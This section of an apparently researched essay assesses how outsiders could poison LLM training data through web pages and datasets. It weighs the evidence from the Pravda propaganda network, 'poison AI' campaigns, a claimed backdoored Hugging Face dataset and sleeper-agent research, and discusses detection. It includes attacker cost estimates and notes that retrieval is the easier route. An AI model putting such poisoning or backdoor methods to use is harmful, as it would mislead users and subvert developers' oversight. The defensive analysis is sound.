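Developers who want more instructions than people have written for the purpose can extract them from a web crawl. Some pages are already in nearly the right form, such as a forum thread with a question and several answers, or a recipe with a title and steps. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* includes text from the recipe site Foodista partly because its step-by-step format resembles instruction data. Software can split such a page into a request and a response. For ordinary prose, a language model can write a question that the document answers, or fill in a template taken from a real user's query.

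A page must pass several selection steps before its text enters the training set. First, a crawler has to fetch the page, which the site may forbid. Extraction software then strips out menus, advertisements and sometimes readers' comments. Further filters remove duplicates, text in unwanted languages, pages from blocked sites and poor-quality text. The developer then looks for passages that can become instruction pairs, and these pairs usually go through more checks before they are added to the final mix.

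The losses at each stage multiply. Graf and colleagues estimated that about 4% of texts added to pages with comments would survive extraction and filtering for a pretraining corpus. If, hypothetically, one in ten of those then became an instruction pair, an outsider would have to add 25,000 texts to get 100 pairs. Generating 25,000 texts is cheap, but the attacker still has to get them all published.

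Conversion also changes the effect a planted text can have. A model that rewrites the passage may well drop an odd trigger phrase, but it is more likely to keep a brand name or a false claim, because these are part of the content. Rewriting could even help the attacker by turning a doubtful sentence deep in an article into a direct answer to a question. A developer who has a trusted model write fresh answers, as the Olmo 3 team did for chat prompts, avoids this but loses any information on the page that the model lacks.

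### Cases so far

In a complete case of poisoning, somebody publishes the text, a developer trains on it, and the model changes as a result. None of the public cases below has all three parts for fine-tuning data.

| Case | Published | Entered a training set | Changed a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda news network | Yes, millions of articles | Not established | Not established, and web search could explain the results |
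| Activist campaigns | Probably, amount unclear | Not established | Not established |
| Backdoored dataset on Hugging Face | Claimed, unverified | Downloads claimed, training unknown | Not tested |
| Lapsed addresses in image datasets | No malicious image found | No evidence | No evidence |

The last row comes from Carlini and colleagues' search for signs that someone had already used the weakness they found. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. One domain fit among those hosting more than ten CC-3M images, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, over 170 million images had changed since the original release, but the researchers found nothing malicious among the few thousand domains they checked. This is decent evidence that the method wasn't in wide use by August 2022, but it doesn't cover later years or text.

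#### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of over 190 websites that publish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual model, summarises investigations of it. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, and later investigations counted over 3.6 million articles from that year, or nearly 10,000 a day. The network apparently aimed to flood AI training data rather than reach human readers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) audited ten leading chatbots, which repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their responses.

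If articles average 500 tokens, writing about 3.6 million of them by hand would cost about $20 million at the wages in Musser's cost model, while generating them would cost about $1,800 at $1 per million tokens. Cheap text matters most at this scale, although a network can also copy existing articles for almost nothing.

The audit figure doesn't establish that any model learned from the articles. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and they can repeat what they find on the network's pages without any change to the model's parameters. This is especially likely with obscure claims, because a search may return little except the sites that promote them. A model that did learn a false narrative in training could also have learned it from another source, since propaganda rarely appears in only one place.

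A researcher could separate these explanations by asking the same questions with web search off, and by including a model whose training data predates the articles. If the false claims disappear without search, retrieval explains them. If the newer model still makes them and the older one doesn't, training is the more likely cause, though the claims could have come from a source other than the network.

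The distinction also affects a chatbot's operator, who can block the network's sites from search results in a day but may have to train the model further to remove a claim it learned in training. Retrieval is the easier route for the attacker, because a page only has to rank well in a search and doesn't have to pass a developer's filters months in advance.

The TildeOpen developers saw training on the network's articles as a real risk, so they excluded its domains, along with other sites under EU sanctions, and filtered their Russian-language data by topic. They knew of no earlier language model whose developers had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way. If they are right, the network's articles may well have entered other developers' corpora, but this is an inference from the lack of filters, and it concerns general web text rather than instruction pairs.

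#### Activist campaigns

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes a growing online movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. Such campaigns, including the Poison Fountain project mentioned earlier, show that people want to poison models and are willing to say so, but not that any developer has trained on the material.

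Their goal is also unusually demanding. The near-constant poison counts apply to narrow planted behaviours, whereas Halder and colleagues found that general loss of quality depends on the poison rate. Making a model worse at everything therefore means poisoning a share of the corpus. Even 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 15 billion tokens, all of which would have to get past the developer's filters. Developers can also collect a public campaign's material and train a filter on it.

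Successful poisoning would be hard to recognise because chatbots already make mistakes, and a small drop in reliability could have many causes besides poisoned pages. A campaign that planted one distinctive falsehood would be easier to trace than one that spread general nonsense.

#### Datasets on Hugging Face

The closest thing to a fine-tuning case is a May 2026 blog post, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*. Its anonymous writer claims to have uploaded a backdoored dataset that stayed online for six months. A copy of the post on another site adds that 2,400 people downloaded the dataset, that Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours of a report, and that the company had no way to warn the people who had it. Nobody appears to have confirmed any of these claims.

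Even if every detail is true, the claim shows only that the data was downloaded. The writer didn't find out who had the data and never tested a deployed model. A download can be an automated copy or a student's experiment, and many people who download a dataset never train on it. The claim raises more concern about what happens after the poisoning is discovered, because removing a dataset from a website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

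An intruder who controlled the hosting site could do much more damage than a single uploader by altering datasets that developers already trust. Hugging Face suffered a breach of its cloud credentials, but Secure Blink's *Hugging Face confirms AI driven breach of cloud credentials* reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Altering datasets this way would require a serious break-in, but placing each poisoned sample would then cost almost nothing. A hash published before the break-in would help developers spot the change.

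#### Demonstrations by security researchers

Security companies have shown what could happen after a developer adopts poisoned material. In *Trained to betray*, the November 2026 post from Microsoft, Minnich and colleagues discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. They identify no victim in their summary. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* also presents research tests. In one, the company's researchers altered an agent's fine-tuning data themselves. They suggest that an attacker could contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset, but the test starts after that step.

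Two days before *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described how editing fewer than ten neurons could plant a hidden behaviour in a capable agent without any poisoned data. It also reported that advanced AI agents could detect the edits. With this method, an attacker who can persuade people to download a finished model needs no samples, so using machine-written text saves no money.

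### Finding out whether a sample got in

The shortage of complete cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried to poison training data. Backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), so a developer could release one and receive no complaints. A model with no trigger that slightly favours one brand may look like a model that was trained on a lot of advertising.

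Open training data makes it much easier to check whether a planted sample was included. *Who Put the I in AI?* searched the whole Tülu 3 instruction mix, about 0.65 billion tokens, for exact phrases. Anyone who knew the wording of a planted sample could do the same. This method would miss a sample that a developer had reworded, and most commercial developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't search it.

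Even a match does not show that OLMo 2, an open model, was trained to imitate the planted sample. The study used one version of Dolma as a stand-in for the model's pretraining data, whose actual mix was different. It also searched OLMo 2's preference data, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one for each prompt, and counted matches in both. A planted sample found there might be a rejected answer, which the developer would have used to train the model away from the behaviour the attacker wanted.
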